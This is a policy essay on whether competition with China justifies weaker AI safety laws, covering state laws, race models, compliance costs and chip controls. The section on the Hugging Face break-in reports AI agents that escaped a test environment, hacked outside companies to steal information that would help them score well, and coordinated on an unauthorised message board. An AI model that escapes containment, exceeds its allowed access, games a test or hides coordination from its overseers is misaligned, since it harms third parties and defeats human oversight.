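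The super PAC Leading the Future made an early target of Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its heads said that laws like his would "open the door for China to win the global race for AI leadership", as quoted in TechCrunch's *a16z-backed super PAC is targeting Alex Bores*.

The law is modest compared with that warning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, about a hundredth of what the committee raised. Leading the Future didn't stop the act, but a well-funded campaign against one sponsor may discourage other legislators from proposing similar bills, though nobody could count how many bills it deterred.

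### Is the race a sales pitch?

Critics of the race argument often start with who benefits from it. In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (August 2024), Werner argued that AI laboratories had replaced a story about benefits for all humanity with one about rival nations. Werner thought the change helped the laboratories because alarm about China is almost the only thing that still wins money from both parties in Washington, and because a company that is vital to national security can help write its own rules. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, made a similar point to Transformer: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

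The best evidence is an episode from 2017, which Transformer recounts from the New Yorker. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of federal money to compete. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

A company's financial interest in a claim is a good reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI used wrong figures when he told Congress that China was spending three times as much as America. Andreessen Horowitz, which had at least as much money at stake, was right when it wrote that Chinese companies were catching up.

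Interest explains the conclusions better than it explains the premise. Transformer's account shows companies that all accept the race and draw very different lessons from it:

| Speaker | Main business | What it said competition with China requires |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz | Investing in AI and other technology companies | Rejecting SB 1047 |
| OpenAI | AI models | Preemption of state laws, faster data centre construction, looser copyright rules |
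| Nvidia | Chips | Fewer limits on chip exports |
| Palantir, Scale AI | Software, data and AI services, including for the military | A bigger Pentagon budget for AI |
| Anthropic | AI models | Tighter limits on chip exports |

Each company's answer would help its own business. If the race really required a particular policy, a company that makes chips and a company that buys them would probably agree more.

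Anthropic is a partial exception. Its request for export controls fits the pattern, since they hold back its Chinese competitors, but it also endorsed SB 53, which applies to Anthropic itself. That endorsement may also be self-interested, because a large laboratory can afford to comply with rules that a start-up can't, a point Andreessen Horowitz made about the cost of lawyers under SB 1047. Even so, Anthropic shows that a company can believe in the race, perhaps more strongly than any other in the industry, and still ask for safeguards.

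Politicians have also combined calls for competing with China and for safeguards. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden insisted that America, not China, must lead in AI, and warned that without safeguards AI "could spawn new threats". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites the address while arguing that fear of falling behind has become a powerful political argument against regulation. It has, but the address shows that this fear doesn't have to lead to weaker safeguards.

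### Does the race story misread China?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of advanced AI, and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that China did not appear to be racing towards AGI. They said that most of its influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close, its leaders had not made it a national priority, and there was no sign of a huge state project to build it. In their view, the real race to AGI was between American companies that used "the spectre of Chinese AGI" to justify themselves. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh as writing that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

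This argument is more convincing about the Chinese government than about Chinese companies. Beijing's AI Plus plan doesn't mention AGI, and Transformer notes that the state hasn't gathered the country's compute in one place, which a serious national AGI project would need. But the latest five-year plan does mention AGI, and several leading Chinese laboratories say they are trying to build it. Transformer plays down their ambitions by comparing the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. That comparison looks dated now that DeepSeek has raised nearly $16 billion in a single round.

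The criticism also applies to only one version of the race argument, the fear that China will reach AGI first and dominate the world. Whether China is trying to reach AGI matters a great deal to that fear. China's views on AGI hardly matter if the concern is that Chinese companies will take customers from American ones, or that Chinese hackers will get the best tools first.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's argument about regulation is stronger. American companies have told policymakers that China has little interest in rules, but China's cabinet has been working on a general AI law since 2023, and in February 2025 Chinese AI institutions launched a counterpart to other countries' government AI safety institutes. Some Chinese rules exist to censor political topics, so they aren't equivalent to the tests in SB 1047, but they do disprove the claim that only American companies have rules to follow.

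The story of a race with China may also weaken safeguards in China. Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. A Chinese participant there pointed to the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

These critics have interests too, and they aren't independent of one another. Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the paper behind Transformer's investigation with the article's author and the publication's editor, so the two critiques should count as one. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks and so has its own reasons to favour safeguards. The foundation once gave OpenAI $30 million. It also funded RAND and the Georgetown centre CSET, two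 of the institutions that Transformer credits with shaping Biden's policy of containing China, so it has supported people who helped build the race policy as well as people who attack it.

### Does it distort law-making?

Arbel and Tokson, law professors at Alabama and Utah, accept that an American lead in AI is worth having. They object to treating it as a reason to skip the cost-benefit analysis that lawmakers apply to medicines, cars and power plants. Unlike a race, competition in AI has no finish line after which the winner can relax, so a lead is a limited and temporary benefit that officials should weigh against the harm that faster and less careful development might do.

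One striking example is a memo on military AI in which Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is a safeguard that means making an AI system do what people intend. Hegseth may be right in some cases, such as defence against drones, where a slow system is useless. But his statement covers every military use of AI, and the two risks surely differ between a program that sorts supplies and one that chooses targets.

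They also argue that speeding up doesn't create much of a lead, because knowledge leaks to competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 without revealing how it worked. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. If Washington relaxes a rule so that American laboratories can move faster, Chinese laboratories may soon move faster too, and both countries will have given up the safeguard.

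The argument is weaker where a lead depends on things that don't leak. Arbel and Tokson concede that advanced chipmaking machines and stealth aircraft have kept their makers ahead for decades. They also expect a rival to catch up once its own AI systems begin to improve themselves, but that requires enough chips to run them. They published the essay in May 2026, before METR reported its evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, so they had less reason to take that possibility seriously.

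They also don't measure how much the race has changed American law. State legislators heard the argument many times and still passed several safety laws, which suggests that the distortion has limits. It has probably mattered most in the executive branch, where one president could rescind another's order in a day, and in Congress, which has passed no general law on frontier models for lobbyists to overturn.

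### The government steps in

The Trump administration increased some government oversight of AI in 2026, so its record that year isn't simply one of deregulation. In June an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before their release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a Lawfare analysis from October, concludes that it amounts to a licensing system in practice.

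Taking two leading models off the market for 19 days is a stronger intervention than anything SB 53 requires. The government did this with a legal tool designed to keep technology from foreign rivals, so competition with China can justify tight control of American companies as well as freedom for them.

This kind of control is less transparent than the safeguards that states have passed. A developer can read SB 53 to learn what it has to do, and the public can read the safety plans that the law makes developers publish. The federal framework offers neither, and The Information reported that as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about it. Officials who can hold back a model in secret might prevent a disaster, but they might also favour a friendly company or punish a critical one, and outsiders would struggle to tell which they had done.

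### What Americans say about speed

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing "too fast", while 8 percent said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll from September, cited by Our World in Data, 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These results are awkward for committees that campaign against laws they say would slow AI down. But the results don't show how people would choose between a particular safety rule and a lead over China, because someone can think AI is moving too fast and still want the United States to stay ahead.

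## Would stronger safeguards cost the United States its lead?

Stronger safeguards would probably not end the American lead if they resemble the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed. One detailed estimate puts the cost of such rules at 1 to 2 percent of the cost of training a model, which is equivalent to less than a week of progress. The best American models are about seven months ahead of China's. Tighter control over how companies train and test their models causes longer delays. In 2026 OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks while it put such controls in place. Safeguards would threaten the lead only if they delayed every leading American laboratory for months.

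### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used a simple mathematical model to show why competitors might neglect safety. Several teams try to build the first very powerful AI, and three quantities decide what happens:

- Capability, *c*, is how good a team is at building AI.
- Safety, *s*, is how many precautions it takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety).
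- Enmity, *e*, is how much a team minds a rival's success. At 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

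Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by an amount Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the follower to overtake. The limit follows in four steps:

1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ.
2. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI works.
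3. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader's AI works with probability *s* and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*.
4. The two choices are equally good when *s* − Δ = *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* = Δ/*e*.

If the leader's safety level were higher than its lead divided by enmity (Δ/*e*), the follower would gain by overtaking. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, its safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, safety rises to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40 percent.

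| Lead (Δ) | Risk at *e* = 1 | Risk at *e* = 0.5 | Risk at *e* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

Doubling the lead from 0.3 to 0.6 reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the enmity, so both sides of the argument over China can use this result. Anthropic argues for a lead of 12 to 24 months partly because it thinks laboratories skip safety work when a rival is close. Critics of framing AI development as a race focus on enmity, warning that talk of "global dominance" makes each country more afraid of the other's success.

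The model doesn't support dropping safeguards to stay ahead, though. The leader already wins at a safety level of Δ/*e*, so going below that level adds danger without improving its chances. A lead is useful in the model because it lets the leader take more precautions and still win.

Another result suggests that earlier warning of Chinese progress could increase the risk. For two teams with enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere from 0 to 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no risk if neither team knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both capabilities are public. A team that learns a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. When capabilities are public, adding teams also raises the risk. If capabilities range from 0 to 1, going from two teams to five raises it from 67 to 83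 percent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another as well as with Chinese laboratories, so some of this pressure would remain if China dropped out.

These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure a lead or enmity on the model's scale. In the model, every team also has the same enmity and chooses its safety level once. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. Many accidents would mostly hurt the country that caused them, which gives its developers more reason to be careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic result with a later model, in which the fear of coming second removes the benefit of waiting and the players race however large the shared catastrophe would be.

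The most important assumption here is how much capability developers give up for safety. In the model, each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. If it reduced capability by only a quarter of a unit, the same four steps would give *s* = Δ/(0.25*e*), and a lead of 0.3 would be enough for complete safety even at the highest enmity. How much safeguards endanger a lead therefore depends on how much they slow developers down.

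### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 replaced SB 1047, the stricter bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. He then convened a working group to propose a policy on frontier models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The state senate passed the new bill by 37 votes to 0.

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report on each new frontier model, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
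| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to the other two, with a yearly independent audit of large developers from 2028 |

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a new model or substantially changes an existing one. The report must include the release date, supported languages and intended uses, according to the law firm ZwillGen. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they apply national and international standards. They must also send summaries of certain catastrophic-risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to CalMatters.

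The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* shows that SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047. Legislators dropped the annual audits, gave companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident, and capped penalties at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in sales. SB 53 doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model, so the burden on them is mostly staff time and paperwork.

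### How much would that slow a laboratory?

The blogger Scott Alexander (2025), in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, tried to put a number on it. Alexander belongs to the camp that wants such laws, but he shows his working:

1. The United States has about ten times as much AI compute as China.
2. The laws ask large companies to disclose their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test for dangerous abilities such as hacking and making biological weapons, and report what they find. Testing is the expensive part.
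3. Two non-profits that do similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, spend about $5 million and $15 million a year. Companies pay higher salaries, so he allows $25 million.
4. He expected OpenAI's GPT-6 to cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train. Testing would add at most a thousandth to that.
5. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staffing and delay would cost more than the tests themselves. They suggested a total about ten times higher, or 1 percent.
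6. He adds another 1 percent for the rules that safety advocates would probably ask for next, outside audits and a way to verify where chips are.
7. An American model that could have been 10 times as big as China's best would be about 9.8 times as big.

A percentage of cost is easier to judge as time. Suppose that the leading laboratories quadruple their compute every year, and that all the money for safeguards comes out of their compute. A laboratory would then reach a given level of compute later by these amounts:

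| Added cost | Delay |
|---|---|
| 2% | 5 days |
| 10% | 25 days |
| 20% | 7 weeks |
| 100% | 6 months |

Rules would have to double the cost of training to use up most of a seven-month lead. If compute only doubled each year, the delays would be twice as long, but a 2 percent increase in training cost would still cause a delay of less than two weeks.

Alexander's figures are rough, and the crucial step from a thousandth to a hundredth is based on a few private conversations. He also assumed a larger lead than Epoch AI has measured, because he converted the tenfold advantage in compute into one to two years. But large laboratories already do much of this testing, so the laws add less than its full cost. Even if the cost were ten times his estimate, or 20 percent, the delay would be about seven weeks.

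He is more worried about rules on the users of AI. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 requires organisations that make decisions with AI, such as schools, hospitals and employers, to assess every year whether it discriminates. They must also tell the people affected and let them appeal. A small hospital that can't afford a team of lawyers, as OpenAI can, may decide not to use AI at all. Since most of the economic gains depend on widespread adoption, a law like Colorado's could do more economic harm than SB 53, even if it didn't apply to frontier models.

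### The opponents' best case

The weakest version of the objection is that any rule helps China. President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States would be "put in a very bad position" if it didn't win AI (Phillips, 2026, *Will regulating AI let China get ahead*). This argument doesn't distinguish a rule that delays US AI development by five days from one that delays it by a year.

*Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply to Alexander, makes a better version of the argument. It accepts most of his points but rejects his conclusion. It argues that the cost of compliance can't be separated from the rest of a company's work. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, but it slows the company down by far more than that, because engineers have to answer its questions and wait for it to approve products. AI laboratories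 depend on trying many ideas quickly, so such delays would hurt them more than most companies.

This friction is real, and a budget for testing leaves it out. But Alexander's 1 percent was supposed to include delay. Facebook's lawyers deal with privacy, advertising, employment and much else in many countries, so their number shows that friction exists but not how much of it a law like SB 53 would cause.

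Conflicting state laws are another part of the case. Besides Colorado's law on discrimination, the reply cites a Washington law on digital likenesses, a California law on disclosing training data and a Utah law that makes chatbots identify themselves as AI. In his Fox News column *China races ahead on AI*, Maginnis (2025) calls such rules a "growing maze" and contrasts them with the 1990s, when the Clinton administration largely resisted heavy regulation of the internet and American companies came to dominate it.

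A single federal law would solve most of the problem of differing state laws, so the problem is a better argument for national rules than for no rules. State laws on frontier models also conflict less than the word "maze" suggests. For example, a developer that reports every incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. AI may also pose greater risks than the early internet did. Few websites in the 1990s could do much harm by themselves, whereas OpenAI has warned that one of its own models may be a critical cybersecurity risk.

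The Hoover Institution has published a warning that overly restrictive rules could drive talent and investment abroad, possibly to America's rivals. There is little sign of this so far. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the four biggest American technology spenders planned record capital expenditure for that year.

The most persuasive objection to stronger safeguards is that rules grow over time. Banking rules expanded after 2008 and airport security after 2001, and neither has shrunk much since. Even *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, a law article that argues for more AI regulation, cites the high costs of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to curb risk-taking on Wall Street. The act raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year. About 90 percent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some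 mortgages and credit lines.

AI law is already growing in this way. California left audits out of SB 53 in 2025, and Illinois added an audit requirement in 2026. Alexander had named outside audits as what safety advocates would request next, so opponents can fairly say that SB 53 was a first step. The $500 million threshold spares small companies the heaviest duties, but a later legislature could lower it. Still, each new rule needs its own vote, and legislators can reject an expensive rule while keeping the cheaper ones already in place.

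If AI systems soon do most AI research and the race is close, every month could matter, according to the reply. METR's evidence that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research makes that possibility more serious than it was in 2025. But a laboratory that hands its research to AI systems also has more to lose if those systems misbehave, which makes safeguards more valuable.

### What China requires of its own companies

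In July 2023 China issued binding national rules on generative AI. Companies must pass a security assessment and a content review before they offer a service to the public, and they must register it with the regulator. A technical standard from February 2024 sets out what they should test, and since September 2025 services have had to label AI-generated content.

Early on, Chinese regulators held back the search company Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while they completed its assessment, according to Chinese media reports that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites at second hand. Some analysts in China warned that the rules might slow Chinese companies more than Western ones. The process then became routine. Eleven companies had approval by early September 2023, most leading models were later approved within weeks, and 346 services had registered by March 2025.

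Chinese models caught up a good deal with American ones during those two years, despite months of delay for a chatbot in 2023. DeepSeek released R1 under these rules. A country can therefore require approval before release and still gain on a rival that doesn't, though China might have caught up even faster without the rules.

The Chinese system is stricter than SB 53 in one respect, because a company needs approval before it opens a service to the public. A Californian developer can launch without approval once it has published its report. The closest American equivalent, the voluntary federal framework of June 2026, allows up to 30 days for review, about as long as a routine Chinese review takes.

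The two countries' rules also address different risks. Much of the Chinese review concerns what a chatbot may say, including about politics, while SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk. DeepSeek's R1-0528 did poorly in American tests of malicious requests, which suggests that a Chinese model can pass its review and still help a hacker. The United States therefore can't simply copy Chinese safeguards, and Chinese companies wouldn't automatically face the same costs that a law like SB 53 would impose on American companies.

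Beijing also faces competitive pressure. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, by Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, finds that China promotes responsible AI abroad while keeping oversight at home flexible enough not to hold its developers back. China has been more willing to spare them new procedures than to relax its control of content.

### Can safeguards make a country stronger?

Abiri goes further than Alexander. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this idea makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, safeguards slow developers enough to matter, and being first adds more to security than hasty development takes away.

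On the first point, he has good evidence that methods leak and rivals catch up. But a delay matters more when the lead is short. Losing three months would matter little if the United States were ten years ahead, but it uses up more than 40 percent of a seven-month lead.

On the second, he collects cases in which regulation went along with faster innovation:

- Britain's financial regulator let new firms test products under supervision. It cut the time they needed for authorisation by 40 percent, and those that completed the tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers.
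- The median time that American regulators took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to about 9.9 months in 2012–2022, while the number of approvals rose.
- California's rules on zero-emission vehicles helped to create the market in which Tesla grew.

These cases mostly compare good regulation with worse regulation. The drug agency became faster after Congress let it charge drug companies fees, which it used to hire more reviewers, but having no review at all would have been faster still and more dangerous. The British firms may have attracted investors because the regulator had picked promising ones. The examples do support the conclusion that a well-funded regulator with clear deadlines delays companies much less than an unpredictable one.

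In June 2026, Anthropic was forced to withdraw its two best models for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). This unpredictable interruption lasted more than three times as long as the delay that a 2 percent rise in training costs would cause, and it happened without a new law.

Abiri's third point is that lightly governed AI is itself a security risk. He expects it to make cyberattacks and disinformation easier in the near term, then to put biological weapons within more people's reach, and in the long term to leave developers with systems they can't control. An American lead does not protect people from a dangerous model that an American company releases by mistake.

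Some safeguards also protect the lead directly. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they keep unreleased model weights from being stolen, and thieves who want those weights may well work for China. According to the reply to Alexander, though, companies already guard weights worth billions of dollars, and stolen weights don't seem to drive Chinese progress. Both points may be true now, but the protection would matter more if the American lead grew, because there would be more to steal.

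### If America slows down, does China?

In September 2026 a bolder claim circulated, that American rules would slow China as well. *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026) summarises the argument, which compares the United States to a speedboat pulling China on water skis, so that if America slows, China must too. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says Chinese laboratories rely on distilling American models because they have only about a tenth of America's compute.

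Trump takes the opposite view. He wrote that month that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

Chinese laboratories would slow down if American ones did, as the comparison to a skier towed by a boat suggests, but the comparison is misleading if it implies that the gap would stay the same. A skier keeps gliding towards a boat that slows. If American laboratories stopped for three months, Chinese laboratories would have fewer new answers to copy, but they could still learn from the models already on the market and would carry on with their own research, so a seven-month lead might shrink to four months.

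The argument is much stronger for a rule that delays a model's release without stopping research, because rivals can't distil a model they can't use. If a laboratory spends an extra month testing a finished model while its researchers work on the next one, the public gets the model a month later, and so do the Chinese laboratories that would copy it. The American developer loses a month of sales but little of its technical lead. Testing before release would therefore reduce that lead less than a pause in training.

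China might also choose to slow down. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin flatly rejects the common belief that it wouldn't. Xi Jinping called for strong oversight of AI at a conference in Shanghai in 2026, and in September China's ambassador to the United Nations asked for a global framework based on consensus. Such statements are easy to make, and Abiri notes that Beijing has warned against any framework that would contain its own progress. They are a reason to test China's willingness in negotiations, but a poor reason for American laboratories to stop first in the hope that China will follow.

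### The break-in at Hugging Face

Weak safeguards can let AI models cause harm, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company had lowered its models' guardrails to test how well they could hack, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026). The tests included ExploitGym, in which a model has to find and exploit software flaws by itself. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They were trying to steal information that would help them do well on the test, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026).

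Many separate agents took part in the attack, running on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that did most of the work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI hadn't authorised, and that about 700 joined the attack. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's staff later said agents had been leaving one another notes for months. The agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI has not named.

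OpenAI's training may have encouraged this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when their intended tools didn't work. Some received rewards after doing so, and rewards make a model more likely to repeat what it did.

The investigation alone was expensive. OpenAI used AI models to search more than 7 billion logs, and three experts told Fortune that the computing was worth $4 million to $15 million (*The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*, 2026). Alexander had allowed $25 million a year for all the testing the laws might require, so this one investigation may have cost more than half that amount.

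Lost time probably mattered more. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". The company had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training in which models learn from rewards, for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also begun to isolate risky work from the internet and to monitor far more of what its models do. Staff are expected to stop an activity if the monitoring system flags a likely breach of an important security boundary and they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

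Some of the delay would have happened without the break-in. OpenAI gave a second reason for the pause, which was early evidence that an upcoming model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities. Forlini notes that the company's published safety policy had committed it to pausing development at that point. OpenAI also told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face alone.

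The episode also counts against the most optimistic estimates of how much safety measures would delay AI development. SB 53 had been in force for six months and didn't prevent the break-in. Better isolation and monitoring might have, but they take significant resources. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as running the models it watches. If that applied to all of a laboratory's compute, the delay would be about seven weeks by the earlier calculation. It applies only to part, so the actual delay is shorter, but probably well above Alexander's five days.

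Even seven weeks is less than a quarter of the American lead. OpenAI's pause also left Anthropic and Google free to continue, so the country lost less time than OpenAI did. A law that imposed the same pause on every laboratory at once would delay them all, which is a reason to prefer rules that each company can build into its normal work.

Within days, on 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the break-in as an example. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require large developers to be able to throttle their AI systems. Alexander had predicted this kind of response in 2025, when he argued that modest rules might prevent an accident that would lead to much harsher rules. Hugging Face had responded to the attack using a Chinese model run on its own computers.

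## Which American policies does competition with China support?

Competition with China most strongly supports protecting laboratories against theft and limiting China's access to advanced chips. Public spending on research and electricity would be worthwhile even if China had no AI industry. Negotiation may also help, and the two governments have begun to talk, but they haven't agreed to slow anything down. The United States can pursue all of these policies without weakening safeguards.

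Three questions distinguish the policies that competition with China supports from those that people merely use it to justify. Does the policy improve the American position relative to China? Would it be worthwhile without China? Does it weaken safeguards? A policy that speeds up both countries equally doesn't help the United States gain or keep a lead, even if it benefits the economy.

| Policy | Improves the US position? | Worthwhile without China? | Weakens safeguards? |
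|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting chip sales and rentals | Probably, by keeping China short of compute | Mostly not | No |
| Selling China older chips | Unproven, since China orders few | Yes, for the revenue | No |
| Protecting laboratories against theft | Yes | Yes, because criminals and other states steal too | No, it adds to them |
| Public spending on research and energy | Energy yes, research less so because results spread | Yes | Not AI safeguards, though faster permits may mean weaker environmental review |
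| Negotiating with China | Depends on the terms | Doesn't apply | No, it could add some |

### How the chip controls work

The Biden administration introduced the controls on AI chips in 2022. A company that wants to send a powerful chip to China must apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security for a licence, which the bureau can refuse. The rules also cover chips made abroad, because factories in Taiwan and elsewhere depend on American technology.

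The bureau measures a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can do in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

Chip designers can work out from any such limit what they can still sell. The 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it both calculated fast and exchanged data quickly with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold China the slower version as the H800. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the data-exchange condition, and Nvidia designed the H20, with a TPP of only about 2,400. The H20 is poor at training models, but its fast memory makes it good at running trained ones.

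US policy has changed direction several times since. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system. Four months later the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the controls have clearly expanded over the long term, though "in fits and starts".

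### Do the controls hold China back?

US export controls on chips have probably held back China's compute a good deal and its models somewhat less. Epoch AI's comparison of Horinger with Colossus 2 shows how large the compute gap can be, and DeepSeek's chief executive has called the chip ban the company's main problem. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. He was defending his government's policy, but the other evidence supports the same conclusion.

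Chinese models are nonetheless only about seven months behind. Opponents say this proves the controls don't work. Supporters answer that the gap would be smaller, or gone, if China could buy whatever it wanted. Nobody can test that, and both sides have fit new events into their case. When DeepSeek released R1, many people concluded that the controls had failed, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic, quoted by ChinaTalk, thought the release made them "even more existentially important than they were a week ago".

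The argument is harder to settle because chips bought before a rule takes effect keep working for years, which delays the rule's full effect. R1 appeared little more than a year after the bureau closed the H800 loophole, and DeepSeek had trained the underlying model, V3, on H800s, so R1's success was poor evidence about the stricter rule. Supporters can't cite this delay forever, though. The controls directly affect only compute, and they will have failed at that if Chinese companies close the compute gap while the controls are in force.

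The controls also have a drawback that is missing from American accounts. They gave Beijing a reason to fund a chip industry it already wanted, and Huawei now has customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia.

### Sell the chips or withhold them?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, built his case on that last point. In May 2025, he called the controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. He wants Chinese developers, who make up a large part of the world's AI researchers, to keep writing software for American chips. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that a ban on weaker chips would give Huawei the Chinese market and, through it, the money to compete with Nvidia abroad.

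Two opposite policies have been defended as ways to beat China. Sacks and Huang would sell it chips to keep it dependent on America, while Amodei would withhold them to keep it short of compute. Each side can argue that the other's policy helps China. The goal of beating China doesn't settle which policy is better, because that depends on whether a Chinese company that could buy American chips would buy fewer from Huawei or simply have more of both.

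The administration has tried both policies:

- **April 2025.** It told Nvidia that sales of the H20 to China would need a licence, which in effect stopped them.
- **July and August 2025.** It promised to grant the licences, and Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales.
- **December 2025.** Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25 percent going to the government.
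- **November 2026.** It restricted the renting of chips to Chinese companies abroad, but kept the H200 available under licence.

The H200 has more than six times the TPP of the H20, so the December decision was a much bigger concession than the summer one. But the Chinese government had been discouraging purchases of American chips, and Sacks himself said that month China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted independence in semiconductors. A year later Bessent reported a "paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

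China's refusal to buy H200s weakens Sacks and Huang's case for selling them, which is that sales would make China dependent on American chips. It also limits the harm that Amodei feared, because China can't train models on chips it doesn't buy. But the offer is still risky, because Beijing can accept it whenever Chinese laboratories need the compute badly enough and refuse again once Huawei catches up. China would then get the chips without becoming dependent on them.

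The 15 and 25 percent payments are odd in a security policy. Taking a share of the revenue doesn't make a dangerous chip safer to sell, and there is no security reason to charge for sales of a harmless one. The payments also give the Treasury a small financial interest in approving more sales.

### What is known about smuggling

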